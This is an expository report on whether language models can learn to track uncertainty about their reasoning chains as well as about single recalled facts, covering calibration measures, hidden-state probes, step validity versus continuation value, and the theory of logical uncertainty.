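# Whether language models can learn to track the uncertainty of their reasoning as readily as that of facts

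## The question and the measures used to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model writes "Paris". If the user asks whether a small country should adopt its neighbour's currency, the model may write a twenty-step argument that combines recalled facts about trade and inflation with inferences from those facts and ends with a recommendation. Both answers are equally fluent, and either can be wrong. People who rely on such systems would like to know how far to trust each answer, and it would help a great deal if the model itself contained that information.

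*Factual uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether a single recalled claim is true, such as a claim about which city is a country's capital. It is fairly clear what tracking this uncertainty would mean. Over many such questions, some quantity inside the model should be high when the model's answer is right and low when it is wrong.

*Reasoning-chain uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether a sequence of steps supports its conclusion. In a twenty-step argument, a model could have a good estimate of whether the final recommendation is right but no signal about whether step seven follows from step six. It could also judge the steps well and still have a poor estimate of whether the recommendation is right, since a well-supported argument can end in a false conclusion.

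The length of an argument also matters. If each step in a twenty-step argument independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all twenty are sound is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and a later step sometimes corrects an earlier mistake. But the difference between 95% and 99% rarely matters for a single fact, while it can determine whether a long argument is useful. A confidence signal precise enough for facts might therefore be too imprecise for long arguments, even if it transferred perfectly from facts to reasoning steps.

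Researchers have fairly good evidence that language models can have a usable signal of their uncertainty about single facts. They don't yet know whether models can learn an equally good signal for chains of reasoning, and some of the apparent disagreement arises because studies measure different things.

### What it means for a model to track something

In this report, "epistemic tracking", which is not a standard term in machine learning, means that a model has a state of its own that varies with how likely or well supported its output is. The tracking is *intrinsic* when no separate checking system supplies it.

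Established terms are related to tracking but don't match it exactly, and their meanings can shift between papers. In their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) use "uncertainty" for how spread out a model's predictions are and "confidence" for the model's belief that its prediction is correct. Only confidence, in this sense, can be compared with a right answer. Tracking is closer to their "confidence". It has little to do with "epistemic uncertainty", the statisticians' term for uncertainty that more data would remove, as opposed to randomness that no data can remove. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) adds "epistemic state" for patterns of internal activity that accompany stable retrieval or less stable extrapolation.

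Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model puts in its output to express how certain it is. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, for example, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose among ten bins running from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence can differ from a model's internal signal, since a model can have a good internal signal and still write "almost certain" every time. *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems* also distinguishes uncertainty that stays internal from uncertainty that an agent communicates, in both people and machines.

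A model's wording can match its internal confidence without the model tracking the uncertainty of its reasoning. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step of a model's reasoning as 1 − |D − C|, where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is an estimate of internal confidence, both between 0 and 1. A model gets a perfect score if D equals C at every step, even if every step is wrong, because the formula doesn't measure correctness.

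*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) claims that an internal assessment cannot affect what the model writes next until the model puts the doubt into words, as in "Wait, is that correct?" That looks too strong. Most current language models are transformers, which use vectors computed at earlier positions when processing each new one, so an internal signal can influence later text without any written doubt. Writing the doubt down may well make it easier to act on, and it does make the doubt visible to a reader.

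An external checker is a separate program or model that reads the output and grades it. Examples include a calculator that recomputes the sums in an argument and a second network trained to spot bad proofs. The method in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case. A model answers a question, then a second stage looks for flaws in its written reasoning and gives a new confidence figure. If the same model does both jobs, the result arguably counts as intrinsic because no outside system contributed to it, but any other competent reader of that text could have made the same judgement.

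The same worry applies to signals inside the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, pointed out that a system trained to predict its own success might only be learning how hard a question is in general. One control is to test whether a predictor without access to the model's internal states does just as well. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built predictors that use only an unrelated model's numerical summary of the question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares a model's own internal states with those of other models given the same question. A user who only wants a warning may not care whether the signal reflects general difficulty or something specific to the model, but the difference matters a lot for the claim that a model tracks its own reliability.

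The word "know" also needs care because it can imply belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model's internal states exist to predict text, so they are correct or incorrect relative to the training data, not the world, and therefore none of them is a belief. Tracking requires less than belief. A thermometer is useful because the height of its mercury varies with the temperature, which doesn't require the mercury to have beliefs.

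### Where researchers look for the signal

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer takes in a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds something to it. The vector at a given layer and position is called a *hidden state*. The model turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token, but the earlier vectors contain a lot of information that never appears in the model's output.

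To read them, researchers use *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from hidden states, a method whose record and weaknesses Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed. The version in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is about as simple as it gets. They run the model on thousands of questions and save the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model has written anything. They let the model answer and mark each answer right or wrong. Then they average the hidden states for the questions it got right, average those for the questions it got wrong, and subtract one from the other. The difference is a direction *w*. For a new question with hidden state *h*, the score is

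(*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

where *m* is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the hidden state resembles those that preceded right answers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a working probe is evidence that the information is present in the hidden states, but does not by itself show that the model uses it. A model could therefore meet the definition of tracking and still write as if the information were not there.

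Another measure, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), is the probability a model gives to "True" when shown its own proposed answer. They also train models to output P(IK), the probability of answering a question correctly, with no particular answer in view. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample fifty responses to one question, group those that mean the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and treat the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Gani and colleagues got substantially different readings when they applied three such measures (hidden states, token probabilities and resampling) to the same reasoning, so any finding about a model's confidence depends partly on the measure used.

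A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and one complete instance is a *trace*. Reasoning models are trained to write long traces in which they try alternatives, backtrack and recheck. A *base model* has had only pretraining, which is practice at predicting the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, on human preferences between responses, or on rewards for right answers. Pretraining directly penalises a model for assigning the wrong probabilities to text, but reward training need not, so confidence figures from before and after reward training describe rather different kinds of model.

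### Three measures, and what each one misses

All the usual measures start from a list of answers, each with a score and a mark of right or wrong.

*Calibration* is agreement between probabilities and frequencies: of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts a number on the shortfall. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

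ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. The result depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Mei and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so comparing ECE across papers is risky.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in an answer and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

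*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that perfectly separate correct from incorrect answers give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed from raw probe scores that are not probabilities.

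Suppose a model answers twenty questions, giving 0.9 confidence to ten answers and 0.6 to the other ten, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is their average, 0.15. The AUROC compares each of the twelve right answers with each of the eight wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs, the wrong answer does in 24, and 48 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 48/96, or 0.5, which means the model's confidence contains no information about which answers are right.

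If the model instead gives 0.6 to every answer, the ECE drops to zero, since 60% of the answers are right, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The opposite can also happen. If the model gives 0.3 to all twelve right answers and 0.2 to all eight wrong ones, the AUROC is 1, but the ECE is high because the model's confidence in the right answers is far too low.

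| Confidence on twenty answers, twelve of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten and 0.6 on ten, six right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on all twenty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 on the right answers, 0.2 on the wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.0 |

The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation, but here it ranks the useless constant above the perfect separator. Reading 0.3 as "right" and 0.2 as "wrong" would remove every error from the separator, while no relabelling can repair the constant. This is a reason to treat AUROC as the closer measure of tracking, and calibration as something that a modest amount of labelled data can often fix afterwards.

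AUROC can also overstate how well a model tracks its uncertainty. Yoon and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice tests some overconfident models wrote 95% when their own answer appeared among the options and 85% when it did not, since its absence hinted that they were wrong. ECE is low for any model that is nearly always right and nearly always sure. If a model gets 95% of its facts right but only half of its long arguments, comparing ECE between the two confuses how well the model tracks its uncertainty with how often it is right.

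All of these measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong. For trivia, Kadavath and colleagues could do this by comparing strings of text. In a twenty-step argument, usually only the last line is marked, so a high AUROC on "reasoning" often means that the model's signal predicts right answers to problems that take reasoning. This is valuable, but it does not show that the signal tracks the quality of the argument.

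### What "harder to learn" could mean

The claim that uncertainty is harder to learn for reasoning chains than for facts can mean at least three things. First, the signal may arise less readily without special training, so that a pretrained model has it for facts but has a weak signal or none for chains. Second, the signal may generalise less well, so that a model or probe that has learned it on one kind of argument fails on another. Third, the labels may take more work to produce, because someone has to decide what counts as good reasoning before a model or probe can learn to predict it.

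A probe's failure to transfer from facts to mathematics is easily mistaken for evidence that the model has no signal about its own mathematics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics problems and did recover a signal. The model in the first study may therefore have had a second signal that the trivia probe didn't detect.

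The word "learn" is also ambiguous. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied what a model had already learned from ordinary training, so they left it unchanged and fitted only a probe, a direction in its hidden states. For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the added output, which shows what a model can learn when it is deliberately taught.

A clean test would take one model and collect facts and arguments on which it is right equally often, with the same number of equally reliable labels for each. It would read the model's uncertainty signal in the same way for both, then compare the signal's quality and how far it transfers. Nobody appears to have run this test, so the answer has to rest on partial evidence.

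### The argument that chains are harder, and the case against it

The argument has four premises.

1. *Pretraining rewards calibration on short answers but not on reasoned ones.* Nakkiran and colleagues give a mechanism. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibrated answers if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. For the capital of France it can. For a hard problem it typically cannot until it has done the work.
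2. *The internal signal that serves facts does not extend to chains.* The failed transfer from trivia to word problems is the main exhibit.
3. *Reasoning quality is harder to label.* As Gani and colleagues describe them, long traces lack clear step boundaries, their steps differ in importance, and what a step is worth depends on what came before it.
4. *Training has not closed the gap.* Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models grow more overconfident as they reason for longer, and Yeom, Sok and colleagues, in *EpiCaR*, report that repeated self-training on successful reasoning also produces overconfidence.

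According to the first two premises, models do not learn a signal of uncertainty for chains of reasoning from pretraining, and their signal for facts does not transfer to chains. Even if both premises are true, such a signal might be easy to teach. The labelling premise answers that objection, and the argument seems to depend on it most. If developers could easily get reliable labels for the quality of an argument, they could perhaps train the other deficits away. The premise about training is the most likely of the four to become outdated, because it is based on what people have tried, mostly while rewarding something other than good tracking, and one successful method would overturn it.

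A reasonable counterargument is that a model has more evidence for judging its reasoning than for judging a recalled fact. A model that recalls the year Thabo Mbeki was born has no written steps to check, but in a twenty-step argument it can reread its earlier steps, redo a sum, or try a second method and compare the results. Computers can also verify arithmetic, run code and check formal proofs, so steps of these kinds are easy to label as correct or incorrect.

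Several results suggest that models can learn to track the uncertainty of their reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. This is compatible with the overconfidence that Mei and colleagues found, because Mei's study compared each model with itself at different amounts of reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) could predict from hidden states, partway through a trace, whether an intermediate answer was correct. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) got better uncertainty estimates in mathematics than in other sciences or the humanities.

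None of these studies directly tests an argument like the four-premise one about the currency. The gains in Yoon and colleagues appeared on trivia too, so writing out the reasoning may improve a model's confidence about facts as much as about arguments, and the gap between them could remain. Del and colleagues note that reward training is concentrated in mathematics, and the advantage there may come more from that training than from anything about reasoning itself. The studies also score answers in fields that have an answer key, which the currency argument lacks. Its premises are partly matters of record, its inferences are partly matters of judgement, and no program can check whether the recommendation follows. If uncertainty is harder to track in chains of reasoning than in facts, the difference should be largest for arguments like this, but researchers have the fewest labels for measuring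 it there.

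## How a justified argument differs from a correct answer

A signal inside a language model could track at least four things about an argument the model writes. The simplest is whether the final answer is correct. Another is *local validity*, which is whether a single step follows from what precedes it. A third is *continuation value*, the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from a given point. The fourth is *justification status*, which is how well the premises and steps support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. A signal that tracks one of these well can fail to track the others.

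### Five answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model how many legs one spider and two ants have in total. A spider has eight legs and an ant has six, so the answer is 20. To work this out, the model has to recall two facts and do two small sums. Here are five traces that a model might write.

| Trace | Recalled facts | Sums | Answer | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
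| Spider 8, ant 6. Two ants have 12. 8 + 12 = 20. | True | Right | Right | Yes |
| Spider 8, ant 6. Two ants have 14. 8 + 14 = 20. | True | Both wrong | Right | Not by these steps |
| Spider 6, ant 6. Two ants have 12. 6 + 12 = 18. | One false | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| Spider 10, ant 5. Two ants have 10. 10 + 10 = 20. | Both false | Right | Right | Yes |
| Spider 8, ant 6. Two ants have 14. No, 12. 8 + 12 = 20. | True | One wrong, then replaced | Right | Yes |

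Four of the five traces end in 20. In one of them, the model doubles six to get 14, then adds eight to get 20, and the two errors cancel. Anyone who reuses that doubling for a spider and four ants will probably get the wrong answer.

The trace that ends in 18, by contrast, has correct sums but a false premise, that spiders have six legs. Logicians call such an argument *valid*, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but not *sound*, because a premise is false. A reader who wants to rely on an argument needs signals for both facts and inferences. A model with a perfect signal for facts alone would flag this trace but pass the one with the cancelling errors, and a model with a perfect signal for inferences alone would do the reverse.

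A strictly deductive argument is valid if every step follows. Most arguments people care about are looser. Every step in the twenty-step argument about the currency could be reasonable, yet the argument might never mention that the country would lose control of its interest rates. A checker going step by step would find nothing wrong, but the argument would still give weak support for its recommendation. An argument can also contain a bad step and still support its conclusion, as the corrected trace in the table shows. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts the criteria that researchers apply to steps into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and notes that one step can fail several of them at once. An argument could meet all four criteria at every step and still leave out the loss of control over interest rates.

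*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that sound reasoning matters even when the answer is right if people also use the trace for teaching, debugging, directing software tools or other purposes, because one wrong intermediate step can do damage there. Sound reasoning also matters for predicting whether the next answer will be right, since errors that cancel out in one problem rarely do so again in the next.

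Stated confidence is usually confidence in the answer, so it may not reveal much about the argument. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this in *From Evidence to Belief* by giving two models, both now several generations old, grade-school word problems with worked solutions. In one condition, the solution had wrong reasoning but a correct final answer. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was 0.74 with no solution, 0.998 with a sound one and 0.988 with a flawed one, so the flawed solution raised its confidence almost as much as the sound one.

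GPT-4o behaved differently. On 200 problems, its confidence was 0.92 with no solution, 0.99 with a sound one and 0.83 with a flawed one. It may have detected the flaw, or it may simply have been less confident in answers that were more often wrong, since its accuracy was 54% with the flawed solution and 97% with the sound one.

Kim and colleagues conclude that language models handle this kind of evidence badly, which seems too sweeping. On science questions, the bad evidence was a guess or a vague memory that happened to contain the right answer. GPT-3.5's confidence was 0.84 with this evidence and 0.85 with none, and a worthless argument arguably should leave confidence unchanged.

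### Whether success is still reachable

A reader can check local validity from the text alone, but continuation value also depends on which model is writing. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define it at step *t* as

V(t) = P(final answer is correct | the problem and the first *t* steps)

where the model itself writes the rest. Before the first step, V(0) is the model's success rate on the problem, which is the quantity that Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict with P(IK). After the last step, V is close to 1 or 0, because little remains except to write down the answer. A signal that tracks continuation value therefore starts as a measure of how hard the problem is for the model and ends as a measure of whether the answer is right.

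Suppose a model has just written that two ants have 14 legs. If it usually rereads its sums and catches nine in ten such errors, the continuation value is about 0.9 even though the step is wrong. If it never rereads, the same step has a continuation value near zero. A correct step can also have a low continuation value. Once a model has written that a spider has six legs and treats this as settled, every later sum can be right while the chance of reaching the correct answer, 20, is tiny. In harder mathematics, a model can make a correct substitution that brings it no closer to a solution.

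Developers train one kind of model to judge whether the current reasoning step is correct and another to predict whether the solution will succeed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls the first a process reward model and the second a value model. In practice the two are hard to keep separate, because an easy way to label a step is to let a model finish the solution from there several times and see whether it succeeds. *SCAN* (2025) points out that such a label measures the completing model's chance of success, and that this model makes mistakes of its own. The same step could therefore be labeled "bad" when a weaker model completes the solution and "good" when a stronger one does.

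Local validity and continuation value can also locate the failure of an argument at different steps. They agree in an example from Subhnil and colleagues, where a trace sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then develops the wrong branch, because the chance of success is high before the error and near zero afterwards. But in long traces that revise earlier work, a checker of local validity can flag a step that the model later repairs, while a different step ends the chance of success.

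Often no single step turns a winnable problem into a lost one. The same study ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems and estimated the chance of success at many points in each wrong trace. In more than half of these traces, the estimate never rose above 10%, even before the first step. The traces may still have contained many invalid steps, and a signal of low continuation value would have been accurate throughout without showing which steps were invalid.

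### How confidence in steps combines

Suppose a model writes 1,000 arguments of twenty steps each, and each step is sound in 98% of the arguments. Each step then fails in 20 arguments, for a total of 400 failures. The number of arguments that contain a failure depends on how those failures are distributed.

If 1,000 arguments have 20 steps each, and each step is sound in 98% of them, there are 400 failed steps in total. If no argument has more than one failure, 600 arguments are sound. If all the failures fall in the same 20 arguments, 980 are sound. If failures are independent, the proportion of sound arguments is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. However the failures depend on one another, the chance that an argument is sound is at least 0.60, because the chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the steps' individual chances of failing. It is at most 0.98, because an argument can't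 be sound more often than any one of its steps.

So even if a model's confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated, the probability that the whole argument is correct could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98. To narrow the range, the model also needs information about how its errors are correlated. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that misreads a question at the start tends to repeat the misreading in later steps. This would raise the probability above the 0.67 expected if errors were independent.

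The result also depends on what the 98% means. If it is the chance that a step is sound *given that all the earlier steps were*, multiplying is exactly right and gives 0.67 without assuming independence. If it is the overall rate for each step, the range from 0.60 to 0.98 applies. A signal of local validity doesn't automatically supply either probability, because a step can follow correctly from an earlier step that was wrong.

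Another weakness of the simple product is that it treats every step as essential and every error as permanent. Suppose the twenty steps are two separate ten-step derivations of the same result. Each derivation is sound with probability 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.18², or about 0.97. The conclusion is far better supported, even though the number of steps and the reliability of each are unchanged. The gain disappears if both derivations rest on the same misreading.

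Self-correction has a similar effect. If the model catches and repairs half of its errors, the effective failure rate per step drops from 2% to 1%, and the product, treating steps as independent, rises from 0.67 to 0.82. If it repairs nine in ten, the product is 0.96. These figures optimistically assume that rechecking never breaks a correct step. A signal for the whole argument therefore has to reflect which steps the conclusion depends on and which ones the model has since abandoned, and a list of step scores doesn't contain that information.

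Multiplying the probabilities of individual tokens is worse still. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, note that a trace contains transition words, polite phrases and asides, so the product shrinks as the text gets longer whether or not the reasoning gets worse. Ideally, they argue, one would average over every path of reasoning the model might take to the answer, but the number of paths grows exponentially with length. They use a running average instead. If *q* is the confidence in the current step, after filtering out tokens that seem irrelevant, the accumulated confidence *p* is updated as

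new *p* = δ*q* + (1 − δ) × old *p*

with δ between 0 and 1. The purpose is to keep a record of early doubt that later confident steps would otherwise hide. On mathematics problems from China's university entrance examination, the method gave Qwen3-8B an expected calibration error of 3.6%, against 14% for a plain average of token probabilities.

That is a good result for predicting whether the answer is right, but the formula can't measure whether the chain is sound. Twenty steps at 0.98 give a running average of 0.98, which would be the chance that every step is right only if the errors all coincided. The formula also gives early steps little weight. Mao and Venkat found that the best values of δ were typically between 0.2 and 0.6. Even at 0.2, the first of twenty steps contributes only 0.8 to the nineteenth power, or 1.4%, of the final figure. If the first step is a guess and everything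 else rests on it, doubt about that step will barely change the result.

### Doubt about what follows from what

Probability theory works well for uncertainty about facts, but it gives surprisingly little help with uncertainty about deductive steps.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows what program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input might depend on a coin toss they didn't see, and no amount of thought will tell them how the coin landed. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which they haven't worked out but could by thinking alone. The first kind of uncertainty is empirical and the second is *logical uncertainty*.

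The laws of probability don't allow the second kind of doubt, which comes from limited computation rather than missing information. They require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit in question is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. An ideal reasoner must then be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to each deductive step in an argument. Either step seven follows from step six or it doesn't, and an ideal reasoner gives the claim that it follows a probability of 1 or 0. Being 98% sure is a failing by that standard, though it is sensible for anyone with limited time.

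Being 80% sure of someone's year of birth involves no such failing, since an ideal reasoner with patchy records might well be 80% sure too. So the theory describes good uncertainty about facts, but its ideal reasoner never has any doubts about deduction. Looser arguments, such as the one about the currency, involve both kinds of uncertainty. An ideal reasoner could hold that the evidence supports adopting the currency to degree 0.7, and a limited reasoner could be unsure whether 0.7 is the right figure.

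The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this problem in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). A standard defence of the probability laws is the Dutch book argument. If a person's betting odds break the laws, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hacking replied, roughly, that "whatever happens" should cover only the possibilities the person hasn't yet ruled out. Someone can know two premises and the rule that connects them but still not know the conclusion, because they haven't yet worked it out. Until they do, they can doubt it without breaking any rule.

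Proposals like Hacking's relax the probability laws until someone has proved the implication. They make it reasonable to doubt a theorem before then but, as Garrabrant and colleagues complain, don't specify how much doubt is appropriate. Under such a proposal, a signal that gave every unchecked step a probability of 0.3 would be as acceptable as one that gave 0.9.

*Logical Induction* keeps the bookmaker but limits the strategies he can compute. A reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every statement in a formal language, and the share pays $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) makes unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition.

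Suppose statements like "this digit of π is a 7" are traded for digits too remote to compute in time. If their price kept dropping to 7 cents, a trader could buy every time it did, collect a dollar on about one share in ten, and gain an average of 3 cents a share forever. Since no trader can do that, the price must settle near 10 cents. Similar arguments show that prices become logically consistent in the limit, and that the reasoner comes to believe whole families of theorems long before the slow process proves them, provided that a fast program can list them. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning.

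There is also a guarantee of calibration. Among the statements to which the reasoner gives a probability of about 80%, the share that are true converges to about 80%, if it converges at all. It may not converge when the statements are correlated. For example, statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with the whole block true or false depending on one digit of π that the reasoner can't compute. The right probability for each statement is 50%, but if a block of a billion statements turns out to be true, the reasoner's record will look terrible. Steps within an argument can be correlated in the same way. If one misreading spoils twenty steps, an experimenter who counts them as twenty separate failures will misjudge how good the model's confidence was.

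These results show that a reasoner with limited computation can in principle have sensible, calibrated doubt about logical consequences, but not that any language model does. The guarantees hold only in the limit, and no algorithm can compute in general how long the reasoner will take to get close, so the probabilities it assigns to the first million arguments could all be bad. Garrabrant and colleagues call the method impractical.

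Two features of the theory matter for language models. First, the calibration guarantee that covers awkward cases like the blocks holds only if the reasoner can find out how earlier statements turned out before it assigns a probability to the next one. That feedback is easy to get for arithmetic but may never come for arguments about currencies. Second, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to conclusions, not arguments. The paper compares it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. This is a good way to judge whether a claim is true, but it doesn't require judging whether the reasoning behind the latest claim holds up. A language model could therefore have well-calibrated confidence in conclusions and still be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one.

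### Is the difference only one of degree?

One could object that recalling facts and reasoning in steps differ less than this suggests. Recall can involve several steps. To name the continent that hosted the 2010 men's football World Cup, a model has to get from the tournament to South Africa and then to Africa, even if it writes only one word. If it misremembered the host as Nigeria, it would still be right, but for the wrong reason. A model can also recall a proof much as it recalls the name of a capital city, and may do so if it has seen thousands of copies of the proof, as with the standard one that the square root of 2 is irrational.

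The objection is right about these cases, so the difference can't be defined by length or by whether there is written reasoning. For a single recalled fact, the four targets are nearly the same, because there are no intermediate steps to get wrong and the chance of success is just the chance of remembering correctly. Two steps are enough to make the targets differ, and longer chains create more ways for them to do so.

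But doubt about a fact still differs in kind from doubt about reasoning, because the two are settled differently. A model that is unsure which country hosted a tournament needs a record of the tournament. Thinking for longer might help it remember something relevant, but can't supply a fact that isn't in its memory. If the model is instead unsure whether a proof works, the written proof contains everything it needs to check, even if it first produced the proof from memory. Most real arguments raise both kinds of doubt, sometimes in the same sentence.

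Memorised proofs also make experiments harder to interpret. If a model has seen the test problems and their solutions in training, a signal that predicts its success may be tracking how well it remembers them. The experimenter would then be measuring factual uncertainty rather than uncertainty about reasoning. Experimenters can check for this easily by changing the numbers in the problems so that a remembered solution no longer gives the right answer.

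## How models track what they know about single facts

For a single recalled fact, a useful signal only has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have found such signals in many models and have some idea of how they arise, but they disagree about what the signals measure. A high value might mean that the answer is true, or only that the model retrieved it easily.

### P(True) and P(IK)

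Much of this research builds on a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Those models are weak by current standards and their scores are outdated, but later researchers have kept using the study's methods.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when shown its own answer, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Apparently the model could already rank its answers fairly well, and the examples helped it turn that ranking into probabilities.

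Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own, presumably because a model only writes answers it rates as likely, which makes its own mistakes harder to catch. Showing a model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for programs and worked solutions than for short answers.

P(IK) is a model's prediction, made before it answers a question, of how likely it is to be right. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers and counted how many were right. They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict that share from the question alone. If twenty of the thirty answers were right, the target was two-thirds. This target measures the chance of success rather than knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model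 asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and be right about three-quarters of the time.

The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. It did worse on other tasks, though its calibration and AUROC did not always both decline. The table compares a P(IK) trained only on trivia with one trained on all four tasks.

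| Test task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on all four: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

The trivia-trained P(IK) ranked arithmetic problems very well, but training on arithmetic lowered its Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042, which suggests that its original probabilities were off. On the last-word task, it was low for nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Without examples from the new task, P(IK) could be useful for ranking questions but was unsafe to read as a probability.

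P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although the training had used only questions without added context. So P(IK) reflects whether the model can get the answer from either its memory or the prompt.

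Kadavath and colleagues tested how much P(IK) depends on the particular model by comparing two models of equal size trained on different text. They used only trivia questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.48 and 0.41. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but the difference was small, and much of P(IK) may reflect how obscure a question is.

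### Missing knowledge and open questions

Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model to produce P(IK), so their result doesn't show how much of the signal was there beforehand. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, left the model unchanged and fitted only a probe. They also dealt with a problem that trivia questions avoid, which is that a model can be unsure of the next word either because it lacks a fact or because many words would do. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has dozens.

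To separate missing knowledge from open-ended text, researchers ran a small and a large model on the same text. If the small model was unsure of the next token and the large one was nearly certain, the researchers labelled the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If both models were unsure, the researchers treated the text as open-ended. A simple probe on the small model's hidden states could predict the label with an AUROC above 0.9, without access to the large model. A probe trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on code.

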